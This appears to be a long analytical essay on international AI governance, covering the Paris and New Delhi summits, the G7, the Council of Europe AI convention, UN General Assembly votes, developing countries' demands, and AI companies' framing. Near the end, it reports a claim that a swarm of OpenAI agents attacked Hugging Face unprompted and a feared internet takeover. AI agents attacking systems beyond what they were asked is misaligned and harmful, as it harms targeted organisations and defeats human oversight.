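The third summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI (AI Action Summit, 2025) tied the participants' work to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and to closing digital divides in its opening paragraph. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists their priorities, which included AI that is "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", avoiding market concentration and more coordination in international governance. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries that signed. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all EU member states' delegations had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of February 6, four days before the summit opened.

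The United States didn't say which words it objected to. The best guide is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, which raised all three disagreements. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He criticized European rules on online content and said that American AI would not become a tool of censorship. He also cautioned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments, which he said would use technology to gain control over their partners. Most of the speech was about regulation, and its main target was Europe.

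The British government gave other reasons. A spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address harder questions about national security. The Americans, by contrast, feared too much governance. Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington, but the prime minister's spokesman said he was not aware of the American reasons.

Neither refusal fits a division between democracies and autocracies. France, Germany, Japan and Canada signed the same statement as China.

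### What changed by New Delhi

The New Delhi meeting was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). This time Washington and London both signed the declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Iran, and Cuba. The first count of signatories was 86 countries and two organizations (Daily Sabah, 2026, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*), and the final list has one more country.

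The two governments were the same as a year earlier, so the difference in wording probably explains part of the change. In the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), the participants welcomed "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation", and promised to respect national sovereignty. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The mention of market concentration is gone, and the words "governance", "human rights" and "risk" don't appear. The US administration had rejected centralized control of AI at the UN five months earlier, but it had little to object to in this text.

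China and Russia didn't have to accept any language about political systems. The declaration mentions a "Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI", but "democratic" here means that many people get access to the technology. The participants only "take note" of the charter, which in UN practice implies neither approval nor disapproval.

Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration is harder to explain by the wording. If Britain declined to sign in Paris because the text was unclear on governance and weak on national security, it should have objected more strongly to the New Delhi text. That declaration has nothing on how to govern AI internationally, and on security the participants say mainly that understanding it better "remains important". Either the British government cared less about these points by 2026, or they were not its main reason for declining in Paris.

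Politics may have mattered as much as wording. The United States wanted India to join Pax Silica, which it did that same month, and an American refusal to sign would have embarrassed the host. India had also helped organize the Paris summit, but France was the main host, and Vance had come to criticize European regulations. The negotiators also avoided a last-minute quarrel. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft from February 10 that is almost identical to the final text.

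### The G7 at Évian

The G7's members are all democracies, so their June 2026 summit shows what remains in dispute when governments agree on democracy. In remarks published by the G7 Research Group, President Emmanuel Macron said the leaders had unanimously adopted nine statements. None was mainly about frontier AI. In one paragraph of a G7 statement on economic growth, the leaders asked their finance ministers and central bankers to further discuss the risks and opportunities of frontier AI, and asked a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". Egypt, which is not a democracy, supported the statement as a partner country.

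The G7 leaders left out the Hiroshima process, the group's voluntary code and reporting system for AI developers, although officials had updated the reporting system only a month before. They went further on protecting children. According to Tanner and colleagues, they promised age-appropriate chatbots and measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material, and wanted to replace isolated national regulations with a more harmonized framework. The Trump administration opposes global regulation of AI but evidently makes an exception for purposes its voters share.

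Access to American models was the more difficult subject. The United States had suspended foreigners' use of Anthropic's newest models three days before the summit, and the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give allies access to advanced American models (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). The suspension applied to the other G7 members even though they share democratic values with the United States. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, notes that executives of leading AI companies from every member country attended a session with the leaders, and sees the guest list as a sign that the other members wanted to depend less on the United States.

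### A binding treaty among states that mostly share values

The Council of Europe's (2024) convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a better test of what shared values can achieve, because it binds the states that ratify it. It opened for signature in September 2024 and seeks to extend cooperation to "other States that share the same values". The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Israel, joined the negotiations.

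Even so, the negotiators disagreed about how to describe repression. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* includes a December 2023 draft with three alternative wordings in brackets. They range from the parties opposing the misuse of AI to condemning its "documented and ongoing use" by some states for repressive purposes, often with tools from private companies. The final preamble opposes repressive uses that violate international human rights law, but omits the claim that some states already use AI for repression and the reference to private companies.

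The rules on scope leave out much of what matters most for frontier AI.

| Activity | How the convention applies |
|---|---|
| Public authorities, and companies acting for them | Fully |
| Other private companies | Each party must address the risks but can choose how |
| National security | A party may leave it out but must still respect other international law |
| National defense | Not at all |
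| Systems not yet available for use | Not at all, unless testing could interfere with rights |

According to press reports at the time, the United States wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies. Under the compromise on private companies, a government can either apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe (2024) says in its explanatory report that these can include voluntary measures, so the United States could ratify without passing any new law for its AI companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, three parties had declared which option they had chosen by late October 2026. Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through its existing AI law, and Ukraine will take other measures.

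SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, as saying that the obligations in the Council of Europe's AI convention are so broad and "fraught with caveats" that she doubts anyone can enforce them. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticizes the treaty's national security exemption as "blanket". That is a little too strong, since the treaty still covers ordinary police work and the civilian use of dual-use systems. But each government decides for itself, at least at first, what counts as its national security.

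Albania signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in June 2026, bringing the total to 21 signatures (Council of Europe, 2026). By late October, six of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the text, including Australia and Mexico, had not signed. Only the EU had ratified, so the convention was not in force more than two years after the signing ceremony. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a law article on the treaty's scope. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification doesn't count toward the three.

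Governments with similar political systems were able to agree on a binding AI text, which the United States and China have never done. To reach agreement, these governments had to accept exemptions, and the hardest compromise on companies arose because they disagreed about regulation.

### Can governments split a value?

One argument holds that ideological disputes are like disputes over indivisible goods, so even skilled negotiators can't reach a deal. Two governments that disagree about money can settle on an amount in between, but a government that thinks censorship is wrong won't be satisfied if a rival censors half as much. Leaders who compromise on a principle like this may also look as if they never believed in it.

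Some experimental evidence suggests that people who refuse money for something they hold sacred may still be open to a bargain. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues showed hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers and to Palestinian refugees and students. Among participants who regarded the disputed land or rights as sacred, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence. A symbolic concession, in which the other side gave up something it held sacred, reduced both. But the deals were hypothetical, and professional diplomats might react differently.

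A larger weakness in the argument is that most AI proposals don't require governments to change their values. The Soviet Union stayed communist when it signed arms control treaties with the United States. China can warn the United States about a runaway AI agent, and the United States can respond, without either country changing its political system or endorsing the other's. Values are most likely to get in the way when an agreement is directly about them, such as a treaty on surveillance or on what chatbots may say about politics.

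Even then, governments can choose words that each reads in its own way. Suppose two of them want to agree on how far a state may restrict what AI models tell users, on a scale from 0 (no restrictions) to 10 (complete state control). One will accept nothing above 3 and the other nothing below 7, so no number suits both. But they could both promise to impose only "appropriate" restrictions, if that word can plausibly mean anything from 2 to 8. One then carries on at 2 and the other at 8. (The numbers are invented.)

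Two governments that disagree can both sign a text containing a vague word like "appropriate" only if nobody has the power to define it. If a court could impose a meaning that both reject, neither would sign. Vague wording can produce an agreement where Fearon's model finds no bargaining range, because the parties haven't accepted the same terms. Like-minded governments also use vague wording. In the explanatory report to its AI convention, the Council of Europe acknowledges that there is no commonly agreed definition of "democratic institutions and processes" and says that the drafters deliberately kept their principles general.

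### Do such texts change behavior?

In the invented example, both governments carry on as before, and most of the evidence from the AI summits looks similar. The New Delhi declaration contains no concrete commitments, so a government can hardly break it. Signing in Paris also did not clearly separate governments that would restrain AI companies from those that would not. The EU delayed part of its own law after signing, and the United States, which refused to sign, later imposed the harshest known restriction on a released frontier model, although for national security reasons unrelated to the Paris text.

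The binding convention may not do much better at first. It requires parties to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, and the Council of Europe says that existing laws can be sufficient. The EU is the clearest case, because it ratified the convention by pointing to an AI law it had passed before the convention opened for signature. The convention would bind the EU to do what it already planned to do, though it might also make that law harder to repeal.

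Vague promises have occasionally had effects their signatories didn't expect. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other countries signed the Helsinki Final Act, which was not legally binding. Soviet leaders valued it for accepting Europe's postwar borders and ruling out interference in internal affairs, while Western governments stressed its promise to respect human rights. The following year dissidents in Moscow formed a group to record violations of that promise. Soviet authorities imprisoned many of its members, but similar groups appeared elsewhere in the Eastern bloc, and Western governments raised dissidents' cases at follow-up meetings. Historians disagree about how much this contributed to the reforms of the late 1980s.

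Citizens could quote a promise in the Helsinki text against their own government, and the signatories kept meeting to review it. The New Delhi declaration has no comparable promise. The Council of Europe convention comes closer. It has a follow-up mechanism and obligations on privacy and legal remedies that activists could cite, but neither China nor Russia has signed it.

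## What do states without frontier AI ask for, and is it self-determination?

Most countries have no company that builds frontier AI. At the UN, many of their governments ask for a share of the technology and a say in its rules, which their supporters often describe as a demand to govern themselves. After a UN vote on AI in November 2026, a Russian diplomat said that the countries on his side did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to decide their digital future (Sputnik, *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026). Self-determination has a narrower meaning in international law, and only some of these demands fit it.

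### Self-determination in law

The UN Charter names the self-determination of peoples as one of its purposes. The two main human rights covenants of 1966 define it in their shared first article as the right of all peoples to "freely determine their political status and freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". The same article gives peoples control over their own natural wealth. Colonies used the right to gain independence, but a people can also use it to join another state or to run its own affairs inside one. In a 1998 case on whether Quebec could secede unilaterally, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a people normally exercises self-determination within its existing state, and that a right to leave arises only in extreme cases such as colonial rule.

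The right to self-determination belongs to peoples, whereas governments speak for states at the UN. If Kenya's government asks for cheaper chips, it does so for a state that is already independent. The right also mainly obliges other states not to obstruct a people's choices, and it does not oblige an American company to sell anything.

Some leaders of former colonies have argued for a broader reading of self-determination. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, wrote in 1965 that a state could have all the outward signs of independence while outsiders directed its economy and, through it, its politics. In its 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development, the UN General Assembly tied self-determination to development and called on states to cooperate in removing obstacles to development. The United States cast the only vote against the declaration. It isn't binding, and wealthy countries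 have resisted attempts to derive from it a duty to hand over money or technology.

The Group of 77, the largest bloc of developing countries, treats self-determination separately from its demands for a fairer international order. In the group's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), foreign ministers reaffirm the right to self-determination of peoples "under colonial or foreign occupation" and other forms of alien domination. Seven paragraphs later, they complain of inequitable trade, financial and technological systems and call for a just international order. When the group spoke about AI at the UN in August 2025, it stressed sovereignty, equity and transparency, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

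### What the demands have in common with the legal right

| Demand | Kind of claim | Does self-determination cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable computing power and access to strong models | Distribution | Only on the broad reading |
| A seat where governments write the rules | Representation | Not for a state, which can appeal to sovereign equality instead |
| AI that works in local languages and reflects local culture | Distribution of tools, or control over them | Partly, as cultural development |
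| Control over data about a people and its knowledge | Authority | Yes, most clearly for Indigenous peoples |
| No monopoly by a few states and companies | Distribution, with a complaint about power | Only if the monopoly amounts to foreign domination |

Most of what governments without frontier AI ask for concerns distribution or representation. These demands should be easier to settle than a war of secession, in which the existing state loses land. Computing power can be divided by hours or dollars, so a country that asks for 1,000 chips and gets 400 is still better off. However, someone has to pay for the 400, and companies own most of the technology.

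Governments have argued over a similar demand before. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea would have required companies mining the deep seabed to make their technology available, on fair commercial terms, to an international mining enterprise and to developing countries. The United States refused to join, partly for this reason, and other industrial countries also stayed out. In 1994 governments agreed to drop the compulsory transfer, and Germany, Japan and Britain soon joined, although the United States still has not. Developing countries gave up a strong claim to technology to get wider membership, which suggests that they considered the claim negotiable.

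It is harder to say whether requests about language are claims to self-determination. A government that asks for a chatbot that speaks Wolof wants a tool, which a foreign company could supply. A community may instead want authority over its own culture, including the right to decide who may record its speakers and what a company may build from the recordings.

### Indigenous peoples' claims over data

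Among claims about AI, those made by Indigenous peoples best fit the original meaning of self-determination. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 by 144 votes to 4, recognizes their right to self-determination in the same words as the 1966 covenants. It also recognizes their right to control their cultural heritage, their traditional knowledge and the intellectual property in both. Under its terms, none of these rights permits breaking up a state. The four states that voted against the declaration, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, later endorsed it.

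Indigenous organizations had already applied the idea to data. First Nations in Canada developed principles of ownership, control, access and possession in the late 1990s, after researchers had for years studied their communities and taken the results away. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of researchers and activists, published the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. These principles protect a group's data as well as the personal data that ordinary privacy law covers. For example, a community may want to decide who can use a large collection of its folk songs, even if no recording reveals anything private about the singer.

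In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences aloud. In ten days, about 2,500 people contributed about 310 hours of speech, which the station used to build speech recognition software. It refused to sell the recordings to outside companies and wrote a license meant to keep the benefits with Māori. Four years later OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including more than 1,300 hours that OpenAI classified as Māori. Te Hiku objected that a foreign company had used the language without asking the people it belonged to.

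Te Hiku's complaint was about authority over the recordings. OpenAI would only be defending how the benefits are distributed if it replied that the material was already on the public internet and that Māori speakers benefit from software that understands them. But the complaint is difficult to act on, because members of a people disagree about sharing and it isn't always clear who may consent for all of them. Once a company has trained a model, it also can't easily remove one community's recordings.

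Indigenous peoples' claims to self-determination are often directed at the government that represents them internationally. A state can keep every server within its borders, as many sovereign AI programs propose, and still train a national language model on Indigenous recordings without permission. It would then be in dispute with foreign suppliers over sovereignty and with the Indigenous people over self-determination.

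Narrow claims of this kind can produce binding agreements. In May 2024, after more than twenty years of negotiation, the members of the World Intellectual Property Organization adopted by consensus a treaty that requires patent applicants to disclose their use of genetic resources and of Indigenous peoples' knowledge about them. The treaty doesn't give Indigenous peoples a veto over patents or cover AI training data, but a similar duty to disclose where training recordings came from would be a modest request.

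### The consensus of 2024 and 2025

States have pursued the broader demands mainly in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. The United States proposed the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which covered "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, human rights and sustainable development. More than 120 other states backed it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on March 21, 2024 (Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024)). China was among the co-sponsors (Morning Star).

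In July of that year the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, again without a vote and with American support. About 140 countries backed it, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). The resolution asks the international community to widen developing countries' access to AI. It also calls for a business environment that doesn't discriminate. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said American technology restrictions were not in line with this. Neither resolution was binding or provided any money, so each side gave up very little by supporting them.

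In September 2024, governments promised in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy, to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The UN General Assembly set up both in resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on August 26, 2025 (Swiss FDFA, 2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarize existing research once a year. In the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments and others discuss policy. Speaking for the EU, Denmark's representative said the consensus "sends a strong signal to the world" that the UN still mattered. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, warned that the group's "considerable flexibility" did not mean it had given up its core priorities, including help with building AI capacity.

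President Trump was already in office, and his government let the resolution on the Panel pass. It could have objected on its own, as it did at the same meeting when it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

### The vote on the Panel's members

The United States hardened its position within six months. When Secretary-General António Guterres submitted his 40 candidates for the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed (Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026)).

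UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* quotes the American delegate as saying she objected "with sovereignty in mind" and calling the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, she also said that the UN should not dictate AI governance and that the United States would not hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She criticized the selection of the Panel's members as opaque. Guterres said two UN agencies and his technology office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

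A panel that only reports on research can't override any government, so by Abbott and Snidal's measure its sovereignty costs are close to zero. The United States may have feared that the panel's assessments could shape later treaties, as scientific assessments have on climate change. Its allies in Europe and Asia evidently weren't worried and voted in favor, as did Russia and China.

Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), Ukraine did so because the Panel included Andrei Neznamov, a Russian who works on AI regulation and ethics. Ukraine stated no objection to the Panel's purpose, so a proposal can lose support it would have won on its contents because of who sponsors it or takes part.

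The Panel's co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June, and the first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7. The EU told the meeting that its law intervenes only where the risk is "too high or unacceptable". The EU also valued the Panel's early findings because "the political debate on AI is currently outpacing the empirical one" (EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). Governments had now kept the promises they made in resolution 79/325, which is more than most AI declarations achieve. But neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can supply computing power or pay for training, both of which developing countries had asked for all along.

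### The Russian draft of November 2026

In late November, Russia put a draft resolution to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economics and development and includes every member state. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. According to the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026), the draft's title promised support for the Panel and the Dialogue. Its 13 points affirmed the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI, called for wider access for developing countries, and opposed a monopoly by a few states and companies. Life.ru, another Russian outlet, reports that the draft also covered linguistic and cultural diversity.

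The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Russian officials counted 42 abstentions, but the UN's press release, "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade", gives 47, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

| Date | Subject | Who proposed it | Result |
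|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | United States | Adopted without a vote |
| July 2024 | Access and capacity in developing countries | China | Adopted without a vote |
| August 2025 | Creation of the Panel and the Dialogue | President of the Assembly, after talks that Costa Rica and Spain led | Adopted without a vote |
| February 2026 | The Panel's 40 members | Secretary-General | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
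| November 2026 | Support for the Panel and the Dialogue | Russia | 79 to 57 in committee, with 47 abstentions |

Brazil, India, China, Egypt, Iran and Qatar voted in favor, according to Nakanune (2026), a Russian site that cites the state news agency TASS. India and Qatar had signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States less than two weeks earlier. They evidently thought they could join an American-led supply chain and still oppose a monopoly over AI, and a country that depends on a few suppliers has good reason to do both.

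The Russian envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, claimed that most delegations did not believe the opponents' arguments, but only 79 of the 183 delegations that took part (43 percent) voted for the text. The Group of 77 has 134 members, so at least 55 of them did not vote for it, even though it offered developing countries much of what the group asks for.

### Why the consensus broke down

The Russian draft went to a vote for a reason that has little to do with AI. The US government now opposes many UN texts on development and the environment, and one objection is enough to force a vote. Of the 13 resolutions in the November 25 press release, 12 went to a vote. The Assembly had planned to adopt a declaration on pandemics by consensus on September 25, 2026, but the United States and a few other countries objected, and it passed in October by 153 votes to 3 (Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic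 declaration, but not by consensus* (2026)). US opposition can't explain the other 56 votes against the Russian draft, because only two or three other countries sided with the United States on most of these texts.

The opponents' stated reasons were mostly about procedure. According to EconoTimes's summary of the debate, Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States said the draft favored particular technologies and approaches, and Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus. Russia denied that it was creating a duplicate process.

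Chumakov dismissed such reasons as pretexts and told Sputnik that the real resistance was over technology sharing and development aid. Rich countries do usually want UN texts to say that any transfer of technology must be voluntary and on terms both sides accept, because they don't want to promise technology that their companies own. In November 2024 the same committee defeated EU and American amendments to a text on digital technology (United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*), so the split is older than the Russian draft. But the losing side then let that text pass without a vote, and most of the same governments had accepted China's resolution on access a few months earlier, so they don't seem to object to promising access in general terms.

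Countries with no obvious reason to invent the procedural complaint also gave it some support. Mexico voted for the draft but asked everyone to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because no one had secured the money poor countries would need to take part properly in the second Dialogue.

Russia's sponsorship probably lost the draft many votes. Most of the known opponents have imposed sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. They may also have remembered that in September 2024 Russia tried at the last minute to amend the Pact for the Future, the larger agreement that contained the promise to create the Panel. Belarus, Nicaragua and North Korea had backed that attempt too. A year before the vote on the Russian draft, the Second Committee adopted a text on digital issues from its own vice-chair by 174 votes to 2 (United Nations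 (2025)). The two texts differ in content as well as sponsor, so comparing the votes doesn't show how much the sponsor mattered. A better test would be for another state, such as Brazil, to propose Russia's 13 points.

The draft's language on values doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the draft required respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, much as the American resolution of 2024 had. Both governments also claimed freedom from outside control. In February the American delegate refused to let the UN dictate AI governance, and in November the Russian envoy spoke for countries that refused to let a few states and corporations dictate their future. The two governments voted on opposite sides both times.

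### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

While these votes went on, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization outside the UN's existing bodies. Premier Li Qiang presented the plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where he said AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China offered to host the headquarters in Shanghai and said it would share its experience and products, especially with developing countries. Xi Jinping promoted the plan to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn.

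It built on earlier offers. In 2024 China announced a program of AI training and joint projects for developing countries, and set up a group at the UN, co-chaired with Zambia, to promote such cooperation. The United States made its own offer three days before Li's speech, when Trump ordered his officials to promote complete packages of American AI abroad, from chips and data centers to models.

One view is that the Chinese proposal meets needs that others have neglected. About a hundred countries belong to none of the seven main AI governance initiatives that Chesterman cites, so even a weak organization would give them a seat they now lack. A hospital that runs one of China's open models on its own computers also does not have to fear a suspension like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026. The hospital still needs the computers, though, and because China is short of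 the most advanced chips, it can offer models and courses much more easily than computing power.

The other view is that China is building influence. Officials who train in Shanghai may come to prefer Chinese technical standards and suppliers, and the host of an organization has considerable influence over its agenda. Chinese models may also come with Chinese censorship. China's criticism of monopoly serves its own interests too. In September 2026 Fu accused some major powers of using "digital hegemony" to preserve their technological lead, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026). China is trying to catch up, and would gain if other countries came to see that lead as illegitimate.

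Zambia's vote is a small reason to doubt that such offers win loyalty. Zambia co-leads the UN group with China, but it abstained on a draft that China supported and gave its own practical reason for abstaining.

The two views are compatible, since a government can benefit from an offer made for selfish reasons. Suppose that access to a good model is worth 10 to a country and costs a foreign company 2 to supply. A sole supplier could charge almost 10, in money or in political conditions. If a rival offers much the same thing for 4, the country need not accept worse terms from anyone. Competition between American and Chinese suppliers would then improve the distribution of AI, even if neither gave its customers any say over what it builds.

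## How do AI developers frame these disputes?

The companies that make AI models and chips tell governments what the disputes over these products are about. Until the summer of 2026, the leading developers gave quite different accounts, and each developer's account supported a policy that would help its business.

| Developer | Its account of the dispute | Policy this supports | Commercial interest |
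|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Democratic AI against authoritarian AI | American-led data centers in partner countries | Customers, sites and investment abroad |
| Anthropic | Democracies must keep their lead | Tighter limits on what China can buy or copy | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Every country needs its own AI | Few limits on chip exports | Chip sales to as many governments as possible |
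| Meta | Open American models are a national advantage | No special limits on open models | Outside developers who build on Meta's technology |
| DeepSeek | Open release is a way of sharing | Free use and copying across borders | Reputation, engineers and foreign users |

Anthropic argues that export controls hold China back, while Nvidia argues that they push China to build its own chips. A commercial interest in the answer doesn't make either company's argument wrong, and evidence about Chinese chip production could help settle the disagreement.

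### Democratic AI and its customers

In May 2025 OpenAI started a program called OpenAI for Countries, which offers to help governments build data centers and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. The company said it wanted to spread "democratic AI", meaning AI that people are free to use as they choose, that governments don't use to amass control, and that develops in a competitive market. Partner countries would in turn invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, whose rulers are hereditary monarchs. OpenAI could reply that a country with American systems is less likely to adopt Chinese ones, but that reply would apply the word "democratic" more to the supplier than to the country using the AI.

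Anthropic has taken a stricter position against China. After the Paris summit in February 2025, it wanted "the need for democracies to keep the lead" to be a central subject of the next summit. That September it stopped selling to any company, wherever based, that is more than half owned by firms from China or other countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its products. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In a later paper on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and urges democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

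Giving up those sales is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, although the same policy also keeps its models from potential competitors. Its objection to authoritarian governments has exceptions. Anthropic accepted an investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in the same month that it tightened its rules on Chinese ownership.

### Open markets and open models

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. Most governments that follow this advice have to buy chips from Nvidia, and by August 2025 the company expected more than $20 billion a year from "sovereign AI" sales. OpenAI and Anthropic describe a world with two camps, but a chipmaker sells more if dozens of governments each build their own data centers. In May 2025 Huang called US export controls a failure, saying they had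 encouraged Chinese companies to develop alternatives.

Meta's best-known statement is a July 2024 open letter by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, which could steal them anyway, and would mainly hurt the United States and its allies. He also said openness served Meta's interests. Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's platform as Meta had depended on Apple's. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, which suggests that the argument for openness was partly strategic.

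DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that open release was more a cultural practice than a commercial one, and that giving earned a company respect. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model under a license that lets anyone copy it, sell it and train other models on its answers, which most American developers forbid. Openness also helps a Chinese company win foreign users who distrust it, because they can run the model without sending data to China. Alibaba has another reason to release its Qwen models, because it sells the cloud computing that many users need to run them. Neither company can share everything, because Chinese law places political limits on the output of public chatbots.

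### The employees' letter

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies backed a public letter in favor of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic didn't sign. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, Anthropic denied in its reply that it had ever sought a ban on such models. But it also warned against authoritarian governments building stronger models than the United States and called for a crackdown on distillation.

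On July 28, employees of competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might improve so fast that people could no longer understand or control it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories soon rose from 1,134 to more than 1,300. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement.

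The employees asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. People who disagree about whether to slow down can still want the ability to do so, which probably helped the organizers collect signatures across companies. People inside Meta still disagreed. On the day Zhao signed, Zuckerberg attacked rival companies for a discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reports.

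### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to a wise tree so slow that it takes a whole day to say hello. The Decoder interpreted the essay as a plan for democracies to use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

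He proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law prevents this. By limiting the pace, he doesn't mean stopping the training of models. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

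The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, endorsed the essay within two days. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at the company in recent weeks.

Amodei's plan still depends on the American lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that Chinese companies with a lead would take the risks American companies avoid, and could come to "militarily dominate democracies". Democracies could therefore slow down only by as much as they are ahead. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) reports that Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against distillation.

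Slowing down and widening the lead are compatible in this plan because the lead gives American companies time to slow down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they are 8 months ahead and that stricter controls would add 4 months. They could then spend 12 extra months on safety without falling behind. If there were no new controls and China also slowed by 10 months, they could spend 18. Controls gain time only if they add more months to the lead than they lose by reducing Chinese cooperation, and Amodei seems to expect little cooperation in any case.

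Bauschard, who writes about education and debate, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei never explains how a lead in models becomes military control, since drones also need factories, minerals and energy. He adds that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it has little time left to act, and cites a 2025 warning that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the lead became permanent. This is the commitment problem Fearon described, in which a side that expects to grow weaker prefers to fight early.

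Verification is another difficulty. Amodei sets out four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modeled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks like one where it is answering questions about recipes when seen from outside.

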